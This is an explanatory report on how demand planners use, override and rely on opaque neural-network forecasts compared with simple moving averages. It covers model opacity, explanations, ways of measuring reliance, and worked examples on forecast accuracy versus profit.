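# Human reliance on opaque neural-network advice in demand forecasting and inventory decisions

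## Demand forecasts, neural networks and what makes a model opaque

Demand forecasting means estimating how many units of a product customers will want to buy in a coming period. Shops, wholesalers and manufacturers depend on it because goods take days or months to arrive, so they have to be ordered before customers come to buy them. Ordering too little leads to a stockout, a period when the item is out of stock, while ordering too much ties up money and shelf space and may lead to markdowns or waste.

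Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reports that most organisations generate their forecasts automatically and then adjust them by hand. Demand planners, buyers, stock allocators or store managers may make these adjustments. In this report, "planner" means anyone who receives a forecast or an order proposal and decides whether to use it.

Forecasting software has traditionally relied on fairly simple statistical rules. Some companies now use neural networks, which are models with thousands or millions of numerical settings that a computer has fitted to past data. A planner can redo a simple rule's calculations on a calculator but can't practically do this for a neural network, and so has to accept, change or reject its forecast without being able to tell how the model arrived at it. This is called opacity. Researchers study what people do with such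 forecasts, compared with forecasts from a rule they can follow, and whether sales, stock and forecast error improve or worsen as a result.

### One product through the planning cycle

A shop that reorders a shampoo every week might have recorded sales of 90, 110 and 120 bottles over the last three weeks. Its software uses this history to forecast 111 bottles for the coming week. Such software is typically part of a forecasting support system, which Feddersen describes as connecting to the company's database, charting the data, producing statistical forecasts and letting managers enter their own judgement.

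When the planner sees the forecast of 111 on Monday, she knows that a competing shop across the road is about to close, which the sales history doesn't reflect. This is private information, meaning information that is useful for the prediction and that the planner has but the model does not use. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954, with a statistical model that predicts who will go to the cinema. Even if the model is good on average, anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction for that person. The planner raises the forecast to 125. Changing a forecast in this way, or rejecting it outright, is called an override.

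The order follows from the forecast. The shop has 40 bottles left and wants a buffer of 20, so it orders 125 + 20 − 40 = 105 bottles. The system's forecast would have led to an order of 91. Customers then want 121 bottles. The planner's forecast missed by 4 and the system's by 10, so the override improved accuracy. But either order would have covered the demand, and the more accurate forecast left 24 bottles on the shelf at the end of the week instead of 10. A more accurate forecast does not necessarily increase sales or reduce stock, so studies that measure only accuracy, only sales or only stock can mislead.

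The week's sales now become part of the history used for the next forecast, so a stockout can distort later forecasts. If the shop had stocked only 100 bottles, the till would have recorded 100 sales, although customers wanted 121. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) warn in *DeepAR*, a paper from Amazon, that a model that treats such sales as demand will forecast too low, which can lead to smaller orders and more stockouts. A planner who remembers the empty shelf can correct for this, but if the model has already done so, the planner will be correcting for it a second time.

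People also override forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Feddersen's review of earlier studies lists planners who change a forecast to show that they have looked at it, and departments that push forecasts up or down to suit their own targets.

### A forecast anyone can recompute

The 111 came from a weighted moving average, which multiplies each recent week's sales by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the last for the most recent week:

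0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.5 × 120 = 18 + 33 + 60 = 111

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for its user to follow and recompute. The planner can see its weaknesses in the formula. It leaves out promotions and holidays. Because the weights add up to one, the forecast can never exceed the highest of the three weeks' sales, so it lags when sales are growing. The planner can also correct the forecast easily. Suppose 30 of last week's 120 bottles went to a hotel that will not order again. The planner replaces 120 with 90 and gets 18 + 33 + 45 = 96. A field experiment at a fashion company compared an average of this kind with a machine-learning model, with working planners as the users.

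### The same week from a recurrent network

A neural network is a large arrangement of small calculations. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A recurrent network, a common type for sales histories, works through the past one period at a time and carries forward a set of numbers, its hidden state, as its memory. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, give the update for the simplest version:

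h<sub>t</sub> = σ(W h<sub>t−1</sub> + V x<sub>t</sub> + b)

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the new state, h<sub>t−1</sub> is the old state and x<sub>t</sub> is the current input. W, V and b are learned weights, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The shampoo sales can illustrate how a network with a single unit updates its state. Because products sell in very different volumes, Amazon's DeepAR model first divides each sales figure by one plus the product's average sales. For the shampoo the divisor is about 107.7, so the three weeks become 0.84, 1.02 and 1.11. In this example, the weight on the old state is 0.5, the weight on sales is 1 and the constant is −1, all invented for the illustration. Starting from zero, the state moves to 0.46, then 0.56, then 0.60.

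Another input could equal 1 if the shampoo is on promotion in the week to be forecast, with a weight of 0.6. A promotion then lifts the final state from 0.60 to 0.73. For another product, whose inputs already summed to 2 before the promotion, the same weight lifts the state only from 0.88 to 0.93. The effect of a promotion therefore depends on everything else in the sum and can't be read from the 0.6 alone, even with one unit and four weights.

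DeepAR works the same way on a much larger scale. For each week, its inputs are the previous state, the previous week's sales, the time of year, the product category and, where the company supplies them, prices and promotions. The inputs can also include a marker for public holidays. The model combines these into a new state, which it uses to compute a probability distribution for the week's sales, with an average and a spread. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random value from that distribution, treats the value as that week's actual sales, and moves on to the next week. It simulates the whole forecast period 200 times in this way. The median of the 200 results serves as the forecast, and a higher value, such as the one that 90% of the results stay below, can guide how much buffer stock to hold.

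In place of the simple unit, DeepAR uses one called long short-term memory, or LSTM, which keeps a second memory alongside the hidden state. The update for that memory is

C<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> × C<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> × C̃<sub>t</sub>

where C<sub>t−1</sub> is the old memory and C̃<sub>t</sub> the candidate for new content. The "forget gate" f<sub>t</sub> and the "input gate" i<sub>t</sub> are numbers between 0 and 1. A forget gate of 0 wipes the old memory and a gate of 1 keeps all of it. The gates are themselves the result of weighted sums over the current inputs and the previous state, so last Christmas may count heavily in one forecast and hardly at all in the next.

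During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights step by step to maximise the probability that the model assigns to the actual sales of all products together. Salinas and colleagues' largest test used 534,884 weekly sales histories and a network of three layers with 120 units each. By the standard formula for an LSTM, each of the two upper layers has 115,680 weights.

Even if the planner obtained the whole file, they could not interpret a weight of −0.37 in the second layer as a number of bottles of shampoo. The weight's value reflects half a million other products as much as this one, and its effect changes with the inputs. Last week's figure still includes the hotel's 30 bottles. The planner could remove them and run the network again, if the software allows it, but could not tell beforehand what the new forecast should be or check afterwards that it was right.

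### Use and accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The number of companies that forecast demand this way is hard to establish. The consultancy Gartner (2025) predicted that 70% of large organisations will adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030, but this includes machine learning of every kind. The best-known users of neural forecasts are big online sellers such as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando.

Whether the added complexity improves forecasts depends on the data. Salinas and colleagues reported in 2017 that DeepAR was about 15% more accurate than the best earlier methods. Hewamalage and colleagues compared standard recurrent networks with two established statistical methods and called the networks competitive but "no silver bullets". They suggested that neural networks did poorly in older forecasting contests because a single product's history is often too short to fit a complex model, and the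 patterns in it may have changed over time.

Recent opinion among practitioners has moved towards neural networks, with reservations. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is a review whose authors include forecasters at Walmart and the drug distributor McKesson. They say that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, now beats traditional methods in most enterprise applications. They also acknowledge that traditional methods remain strong where data are scarce or highly structured, and that simple linear models have beaten complex networks in long-range forecasts.

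Neural networks did badly in the most detailed recent test in physical shops. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025) used 46,841 sales histories of hygiene products from 446 stores in southeast Europe, where the typical item sold nothing on most days. They measured forecasts of weekly totals by mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. N-BEATS, a neural network, had an error of 5.13 when trained separately for each product group. Predicting the mean gave 4.95, and exponential smoothing, a classic method related to the moving average, gave 6.36. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an error of 1.96.

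The trees had an advantage because they forecast a day ahead with fresh sales data, while the networks forecast all 26 weeks at once. Hobor and colleagues therefore also ran the networks on rolling forecasts, but these were no better.

Other tests favor neural networks. In *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* (2026), N-BEATS and a related network predicted retail demand four weeks ahead with clearly lower error than a statistical method that splits sales into a trend and seasonal cycles. Some comparisons are also less fair than they look. In the tests in *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026), most of the competing methods received the promotion calendar but the neural network did not, and the paper cautions against reading too much into the network's more erratic forecasts.

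A planner who distrusts a neural forecast is sometimes right. A plain average may do as well on sparse store-level data, though the network is probably more accurate on large, dense data. LightGBM, which won on the shop data, is also opaque, because nobody can trace a forecast through a large collection of trees by hand. Opacity is therefore not limited to neural networks, and much of the research on it uses other kinds of model.

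### What people mean by opacity

People call a model opaque, or a black box, for at least three reasons, and addressing one may not help with the others.

Sometimes a model is opaque because nobody has disclosed its method. A software vendor may deliver the figure of 111 but treat the formula as a trade secret. The planner then doesn't know how the figure was calculated, even though the model is very simple and the vendor could explain it in one sentence by giving the three weights.

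Complexity can also make a model opaque, even when its details are disclosed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend, and considers deep learning models too complicated. Amazon's researchers published DeepAR's equations and layer sizes, but a planner who reads them still cannot follow how the model produces a forecast.

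Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed testing this by asking whether a person could take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses essentially the same test and applies it by limiting the depth of decision trees. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton notes that a linear formula with very many terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The one-unit network above passes the test.

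In a University of Cologne experiment reported in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) gave three groups of online participants identical demand forecasts. They told one group only that an algorithm had made the forecasts, and another that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. For the third group, they explained the basics of a neural network and supplied the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. Participants then rated how well they understood the algorithm on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 3.65 with no explanation, 4.64 for the neural network and 6.36 for the ten-period average. Full disclosure of the network thus raised self-rated understanding by about one point. People may well overrate their grasp of a neural network after a page of explanation.

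The remaining complaint is that a particular forecast comes without a reason. The manual may describe the method well while the screen shows only a forecast of 111. A planner can work out the reason if the forecast is a moving average, but somebody has to supply it if the forecast comes from a network, for example by saying that a promotion raised the forecast by 14 bottles. Conversely, a vendor can give reasons for every forecast and still keep the model secret.

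### Explanations and the two kinds of transparency

Such reasons generally come from a second procedure that runs after the model has produced its forecast. Lipton calls them post-hoc explanations and distinguishes them from transparency because they can be informative without revealing how the model works. An interpretable model doesn't need this second procedure, since people can see from its formula how it produces a forecast.

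Rudin is the best-known critic of explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model that tries to reproduce most of the original model's outputs. It cannot match the original everywhere, because then the original would be unnecessary. Even where the outputs agree, the simpler model may use different inputs. Suppose the shop has always run its shampoo promotion in the first week of June, and the network's forecast depends on the week of the year. The simpler model could attribute the June increase to the promotion and still match every past forecast. A planner who moved the promotion to July would then expect the forecast increase to move with it, but the increase would stay in June.

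Rudin argues that if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, neither it nor the model can be trusted. That standard seems too strict for products like shampoo. Rudin is writing about bail, parole and medicine, and a planner with hundreds of items to review may still benefit from explanations that are usually right. Rudin also claims that simple models often match complex ones when the data are organised in columns with meaningful labels, so there may be no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. This claim applies more readily to demand forecasting, but the 2025 results from physical shops support it only in part, because the simple methods were about as accurate as the neural network but much less accurate than the tree-based models.

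Users need more from a model than the ability to follow it. De Bock, Coussement and colleagues (2023) say in *Explainable AI for Operational Research* that a business user should understand a result, find it in line with expert intuition and be able to act on it. The moving average's forecast of 111 in the week before a big promotion is easy to understand, but any experienced planner would reject it.

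The information a company gives its planners about a model also comes in two forms. Process transparency means telling them how the model computes its output, as the Cologne researchers did. Feature transparency means telling them which inputs the model considers, without showing how it combines them. For the shampoo, feature transparency could be a single line on the screen listing past sales, price, promotions and week of the year.

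That line doesn't let the planner recompute the forecast, but it helps them decide whether to override it. The rival shop's closure is not on the list, so the planner has a reason to raise the forecast. The promotion is on the list, so adding something for it would count it twice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* supports this with experiments in which feature transparency helped people judge how to deviate from an algorithm's demand predictions, even when the algorithm was a black box.

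Without such a list, people may not know what a model leaves out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, which omits the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. With a list of inputs they could see the omission, but they still would not know how much weight to give the crime. The shampoo planner has the same difficulty with the closing shop.

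### Trust and reliance

Much of the argument for transparency is that people will trust a model they understand and use a model they trust. Lipton objected that "trust" has no settled meaning. If it means confidence that a model performs well, a good accuracy record should be enough, and understanding the model adds nothing. It might also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. That willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how often, because a model that fails where a person would have succeeded still needs watching.

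Trust, in the narrower sense, is a user's belief or attitude that the model will perform well, while reliance is how far the user's decision follows the model's advice. A planner with 800 items to approve before noon may have little trust in the system but accept nearly every forecast. Another may trust it highly but still override the shampoo forecast to account for a nearby shop. Researchers who inferred trust only from the record of accepted forecasts would misjudge both planners.

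Experiments have found similar gaps between what people say and what they do. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 students in an operations management class about algorithmic advice, and 94.9% wanted to know how the algorithm worked. They also had the class do an exercise on which spare parts to stock. All students received the same advice, which was optimal, and half also received an explanation of the fairly simple method behind it. The students who received the explanation followed the advice less often.

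Feddersen found a different mismatch when testing three versions of a forecasting screen with real Walmart sales data. Showing the components of each forecast, such as its trend and weekly cycle, reduced harmful adjustments, but users reported the highest satisfaction with the version that showed no components. Wanting an explanation and liking software are not quite the same as trusting a model, so neither result directly compares trust with reliance. Still, the results show that it is risky to infer from a questionnaire what planners will do with a forecast.

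## How reliance on advice is measured

A questionnaire can miss a change in how people use advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a machine-learning classifier that was not a neural network. Participants who saw explanations followed correct advice somewhat more often than those who did not, but both groups gave almost the same ratings to statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy".

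To measure reliance, researchers have to look at the decisions people make with the advice. A trust score is a single number for the whole system, but people decide case by case whether to follow it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect those decisions. Stated preferences for one kind of adviser are not a substitute either, since Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* that they did not predict whether or how people used the advice.

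### Weight on advice

Laboratory studies usually collect two estimates. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Suppose a planner expects to sell 1,000 bottles of sun cream next month. The system forecasts 800, and she settles on 900. Her weight on advice is (1,000 − 900) / (1,000 − 800) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she had kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she had adopted the system's.

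If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Haubitz and colleagues set the weight to 0 in such cases. This treats participants who agreed with the algorithm from the start like those who ignored it, which lowers the average weight. Leaving these cases out seems better, since we can't tell how these participants would have responded to different advice.

The weight can also be extreme when the planner's first forecast is close to the advice. If she starts at 790, sees advice of 800 and ends at 830, her weight is 4, and if she ends at 780, it is −1. Haubitz and colleagues replaced values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also hides cases where people overshot the advice or moved away from it.

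Averages can also hide differences between participants. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the algorithm's forecast, or that half the participants adopted the forecast and the other half ignored it.

### Judging a weight by its outcome

Whether 0.5 was a good weight for the sun cream depends on how many bottles customers then want:

| Demand | Error of first estimate (1,000) | Error of advice (800) | Error of final forecast (900) |
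|---|---|---|---|
| 820 | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| 960 | 40 | 160 | 60 |

The planner made the same decision with the same information whether demand turned out to be 820 or 960. At 820, a weight of 0.9 would have given a perfect forecast, so she relied on the system too little. At 960, the perfect weight was 0.2, so she relied on it too much.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by single outcomes. Going to the best doctor in the world isn't a mistake just because the treatment fails. The paper also imagines two identical loan applications with identical advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging by outcome would make following the advice right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two cases apart.

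Some researchers prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed the advice when it could be expected to beat their own judgement. That expectation can come from past accuracy or from the details of the case. For example, a planner could accept forecasts in ordinary weeks but check them more closely when a competitor is closing down, if the forecasts tend to be wrong in such cases.

With numerical forecasts, a planner can also mix the two estimates. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, this weight gives the smallest expected squared error:

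best weight on advice = planner's error variance / (planner's error variance + model's error variance)

Variance here means the average squared error. If the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 150 bottles and the model's 100, the best weight on the model's forecast is 22,500 / (22,500 + 10,000), or about 0.69. In practice, the errors are often related because both forecasts draw on the same sales history. This shifts the best weight further towards the more accurate forecast.

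In a laboratory, researchers generate the demand themselves, so they can remove some of the luck from their measurements. Haubitz and colleagues paid participants according to the demand that actually occurred, but measured forecast error against the average demand built into the simulation. A company doesn't know the true average, so it needs many past forecasts to judge whether its planners rely on the system too much or too little.

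### What company records can show

Planners at work usually see the system's forecast before making their own. Without a first estimate from the planner, researchers can't calculate weight on advice. Companies could ask for one, but Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then cling to it.

Researchers can measure overrides from company records. The override rate is the number of forecasts a planner changed divided by the number she received, so changing 120 of 800 gives a rate of 15%. The size of an adjustment is the change divided by the system's forecast, so raising a forecast from 800 to 900 is an adjustment of +12.5%. A 12.5% cut on another product would bring the average to zero, so researchers need to report the direction and the absolute size separately. Percentages also exaggerate changes to slow sellers, where raising a forecast from one unit to two counts as 100%.

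A low override rate does not necessarily mean strong reliance. Suppose a planner accepts 90 of 100 proposals but would have made the same decision on 80 of them without the system. She initially disagreed with 20 proposals and accepted 10 of those. In the terms of *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), her agreement fraction is 90% and her switch fraction, which covers only the initial disagreements, is 50%. A record of accepted proposals gives only the agreement fraction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance as the probability of following the system when the person and the system disagree.

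To find out whether overrides improve forecasts, researchers can divide the planner's error by the model's. *The value of point of sales information in upstream supply chain forecasting* (2022) uses a ratio of this kind, the relative mean absolute error, to compare forecasting methods with a baseline. For overrides, the model's forecast is the baseline, and a ratio below 1 means the planner was more accurate. For example, if the model forecast demand for sun cream at 800 in each of two months, the planner changed both forecasts to 900, and actual demand was 820 and then 960, the ratio over both months is (80 + 60) / (20 + 160), or 0.78.

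Averaging the monthly ratios gives a very different answer. The average of 4 and 0.375 is about 2.2, which suggests that the planner did much worse than the system. This average is misleading because a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* describes this bias, which makes the benchmark look too good, and the distortion of percentage errors when demand is low. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, conclude that many existing error measures do not suit adjustments to forecasts for individual products.

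Stockouts distort these comparisons too, because recorded sales then understate demand. If the shop stocks the 900 bottles the planner forecast and customers want 960, it records only 900 sales. The planner's forecast then looks perfect and the system's forecast of 800 looks 100 too low, although the true errors were 60 and 160.

### Separating good acceptances from bad ones

Weight on advice and the switch fraction measure how much people follow advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that it is harder to measure whether they were right to follow it. Over-reliance means accepting advice that made the decision worse, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have improved it.

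Both are easiest to count in yes-or-no decisions. Take 100 decisions on whether to reorder an item, all of them cases where the planner's first view was the opposite of the system's proposal. One of the two must be right each time, and the system is right in 70. Two planners each accept 70 proposals. Planner A can't tell good proposals from bad ones, while planner B partly can. The splits below match examples that Schoeffer and colleagues work through:

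| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, system right | 49 | 60 |
| Accepted, system wrong (over-reliance) | 21 | 10 |
| Overridden, system right (under-reliance) | 21 | 10 |
| Overridden, system wrong | 9 | 20 |
| Right decisions in total | 58 | 80 |

A company that accepted every proposal would get 70 decisions right. Planners A and B override proposals at the same rate, but B gets more than 70 right and A gets fewer.

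Schemmer and colleagues summarise such counts in two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the system's answer when the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is 49/70, or 70%, for planner A and 86% for planner B. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. It is 9/30, or 30%, for planner A and 67% for planner B. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second, so neither means much alone. For a person who chooses blindly, the two should add up to about 100%, as planner A's do. A higher sum suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

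The ratios don't show what planner A should have done differently. Guo and colleagues separate the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from accepting the wrong cases, and the split depends on what the person could have known. If planner A had no way to tell good proposals from bad ones, her best policy was to accept all 100. In that case she lost 12 right decisions by overriding too often, and the remedy is fewer overrides. If her information let her identify every bad proposal, she could have got all 100 right. She then lost 42 by choosing the wrong ones to accept, and the remedy is help with choosing which to override.

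Simply counting mistakes by type can suggest the wrong remedy. If planner A accepted 80 proposals at random, she would make 38 mistakes on average, 24 of them from accepting bad proposals. That looks like over-reliance, but accepting every proposal would cut her mistakes to 30. Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in published studies, where human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone, yet most of the accuracy they lose comes from accepting its errors.

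Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people who always recognise whether advice is correct and follow it only when it is, working with a system that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, one person is right in 80% of cases and the other in 50%. With the system, they are right in 82% and 55%.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten compared only the advice with the final decision, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classes the system's influence as beneficial or harmful. The choice affects the results. If a planner and the system are both right from the start and she keeps her decision, the first approach counts this as appropriate reliance and the second leaves it out. (The review's appendix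 also prints the formula for weight on advice upside down, which would give 2 instead of 0.5 for the sun cream.)

Most of these studies used tasks with right and wrong answers, and 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers. Their measures suit demand forecasting only loosely, because forecasts are almost never exactly right, and a planner may correctly see that a forecast is too low but raise it too far. It makes more sense to measure whether the override reduced the error, and by how much.

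### Why accuracy is not profit

A planner who reduces forecast error may still lose the company money, because ordering too much and ordering too little rarely cost the same. The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose an item costs 4 and sells for 10, and leftovers are worthless. One more unit earns 6 if it sells and loses 4 if it doesn't. Ordering it pays as long as the chance of selling it is above 40%. The best order is therefore the quantity that demand has a 60% chance of not exceeding:

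P(demand ≤ best order) = (price − cost) / price = (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6

If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 200, that point lies 0.253 standard deviations above the mean. The best order is 800 + 0.253 × 200, or about 851. With a cost of 7 instead of 4, the ratio would be 0.3 and the best order about 695, well below expected demand.

Ordering 851 instead of 800 raises expected profit slightly, from 4,002 to about 4,027. But 851 is a less accurate forecast, with an expected absolute error of about 165 instead of 160. A researcher who judged the change from 800 to 851 by accuracy alone would count a profitable override as harmful.

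The same can happen with a single outcome. Suppose the system forecasts 760, the planner changes this to 850, and demand turns out to be 800. The system's error is 40 and the planner's is 50. If the shop orders exactly the forecast quantity, it earns 760 × 6 = 4,560 with the system's forecast and 800 × 10 − 850 × 4 = 4,600 with the planner's.

*Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) reports that, for products with sporadic demand, the most accurate forecasting methods met demand less well than other methods under the same stock policy. The most accurate methods were large pre-trained models, and they tended to forecast too low. A field experiment on human overrides also found that accuracy and profit do not always improve together.

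In the newsvendor example, the planner should ideally leave the forecast at 800 and let the ordering rule add the extra 51 units. If she raises the forecast to 851 and the software then adds a buffer, the shop stocks up twice for the same risk. Researchers therefore need to know whether a planner changed a forecast or an order before they can tell if the override was good.

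## Why opacity might raise or lower reliance

Measures of reliance can show whether planners follow a neural network more or less than a moving average, but not why. Researchers have suggested reasons for both. Some concern what people can't do with an opaque forecast, such as check or defend it. Others concern what people assume about the model, or how much work they avoid by accepting its forecasts. Several of these reasons may apply to the same planner at once, but they lead to different predictions about which forecasts the planner will override.

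### Reasons to follow an opaque model less

Opacity may lower reliance on surprising forecasts while hardly affecting reliance on ordinary ones. Suppose a planner expects to sell 110 bottles of shampoo and the network forecasts 180. The network may have picked up a real pattern she missed, or somebody may have entered a promotion in the wrong week. If the forecast came from a moving average, she could redo the calculation and find out. With the network, she can only compare 180 with her own estimate. If she trusts her own estimate in such cases, she loses the forecasts that could have helped her most, because a forecast she agrees with adds little.

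People resist advice that contradicts their experience. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field study of a ride-hailing platform that recommended locations to its drivers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if the location had not worked for them at that time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else.

Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* describes an online game that Bastani and colleagues ran with 1,011 participants. Players managed a virtual kitchen and had to reorganise it after the chef left. Some received a tip that an algorithm had derived from earlier games, that the server, who cooked slowly, should cook two of the four burgers. Of these players, 19% reached the best possible result by the last round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else. Yet only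 24–48% adopted the tip, while 83–88% adopted a worse but more intuitive one from previous players, that the server should cook once. Some players explained that another worker could cook a burger in 8 steps, while the server needed 12. The experiment didn't compare tips with and without reasons, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have changed their minds.

A planner may also have to justify her decision to others. If she orders 180 bottles and 70 are left over, her manager will want to know why, and may not accept "the network forecast it" as an answer. But accountability can also increase reliance on an opaque model, depending on whom the company blames. Haubitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people valued advice partly because it let them share responsibility for bad outcomes. If a company treats the system's forecast as the default, planners have to justify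 overriding it but can accept it without explanation, even if it is opaque.

### Reasons to follow an opaque model more

When users can see how a rule works, they can find reasons to change its forecasts. The planner can see that the moving average ignores promotions and still counts the hotel's 30 bottles, and she may adjust the forecast for either flaw. Some of these changes will improve it and others will not. The network may have flaws just as serious, but she can't identify them. The field experiment at a fashion company draws on a similar idea, overconfident troubleshooting, along with social proof, the tendency to take cues from colleagues.

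Accepting a forecast also saves effort. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which people can simply copy an assistant's answer from tasks they can't complete without checking it. When copying is possible, the theory predicts that people will check less the more reliable they think the assistant is. Approving a forecast with one click is a task of this kind, and opacity makes checking even harder.

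Some evidence suggests that people make less effort when advice is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on the CVs, and more often selected the recommended candidate automatically. More experienced recruiters drove these effects. The experiment varied the quality of the advice, not its opacity, so it supports only part of the argument.

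### The expectations account

People may also follow an opaque model because they imagine something impressive inside it. Haubitz and colleagues used this idea to explain when disclosing a model's method backfires. They had built a stocking tool for the service division of an equipment manufacturer. The division disclosed the tool's method because it expected planners to follow the advice more closely. Planners in more than 80 country organisations now use the tool and say they like the transparency, but nobody knows whether they follow its advice more.

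Haubitz and colleagues predicted that transparency would reduce the use of simple algorithms and increase the use of complex ones, because people compare an algorithm with what they expect one to be. In a 2019 survey of 226 people by Logg and colleagues, 42% described an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations, 26% as a step-by-step procedure and 14% as a single formula or piece of logic. Someone who expects a set of equations and learns that the forecast is an average of the last ten periods will probably be disappointed, and may then discount advice they would have accepted from an unexplained algorithm. A neural network is more complicated than most people expect, so disclosing it should not reduce their reliance and may impress them.

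They asked participants who had seen an explanation to rate how well the algorithm's complexity suited the task, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "appropriate" and lower ratings meant too simple. The average rating was 3.02 for the ten-period average and 4.55 for the neural network. Participants who found their algorithm too simple put about 15 percentage points less weight on its advice for each point below 4. Ratings above 4 had no clear relationship with weight on advice, so people didn't seem to mind an algorithm that was more complicated than necessary.

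Participants gave these ratings after making their final forecasts. Some may have ignored the advice for another reason and then justified this by calling the algorithm too simple. The link between ratings and reliance is consistent with disappointment but doesn't prove that disappointment came first.

Disappointment can also be justified, as when a planner learns that her company's software averages past sales and ignores promotions. In the experiment, though, participants who found a plain average too simple were mistaken, because the simulated demand varied around a fixed level, and a plain average is the best possible forecast for such demand.

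Other studies suggest that how an algorithm is described can affect how people respond to it, though not always. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Greiner and colleagues found that people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm described as incorporating human expertise. Dargnies and colleagues found that transparency made little difference to whether workers and managers accepted hiring algorithms. Expectations may matter less when people mainly worry about fairness or think highly of their own judgement, as many of those managers did.

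### How far one bad forecast should lower a planner's confidence

Expectations about a model matter most before anyone has seen it perform. After that, planners can learn from its errors, and opacity affects what they can learn. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is good and a 40% chance that it is poor. A good model misses badly in 10% of weeks and a poor one in 30%. In its first week the model misses badly. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence:

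P(good | large miss) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 1/3

The planner's confidence that the model is good has fallen from 60% to 33% after a single miss. It recovers more slowly because a week without a large miss is weak evidence, with a probability of 0.9 under a good model and 0.7 under a poor one. It takes five such weeks to bring her confidence back above 60%. She has responded exactly as the evidence warrants, but an observer might diagnose algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

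Now suppose an explanation shows that the miss happened because nobody had entered a promotion. A good model and a poor one would both have missed. If this happens in 5% of weeks with either model, the calculation becomes

P(good | miss from missing promotion) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.6

and her confidence stays at 60%. Without the explanation she would have blamed the model for a clerical error.

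On average, explanations don't protect trust. Suppose missing promotions cause large misses in 5% of weeks with either model, and other causes produce them in 5% of weeks with a good model and 25% with a poor one. An explanation that rules out a missing promotion lowers her confidence that the model is good to 0.03 / 0.13, or 23%, which is lower than with no explanation. If the explanation identifies a missing promotion, her confidence stays at 60%. Out of every 18 large misses she can expect, 5 come from missing promotions and 13 do not, so her average confidence after a miss is (5 × 60% + 13 × 23%) / 18, or 33%, the same as without explanations.

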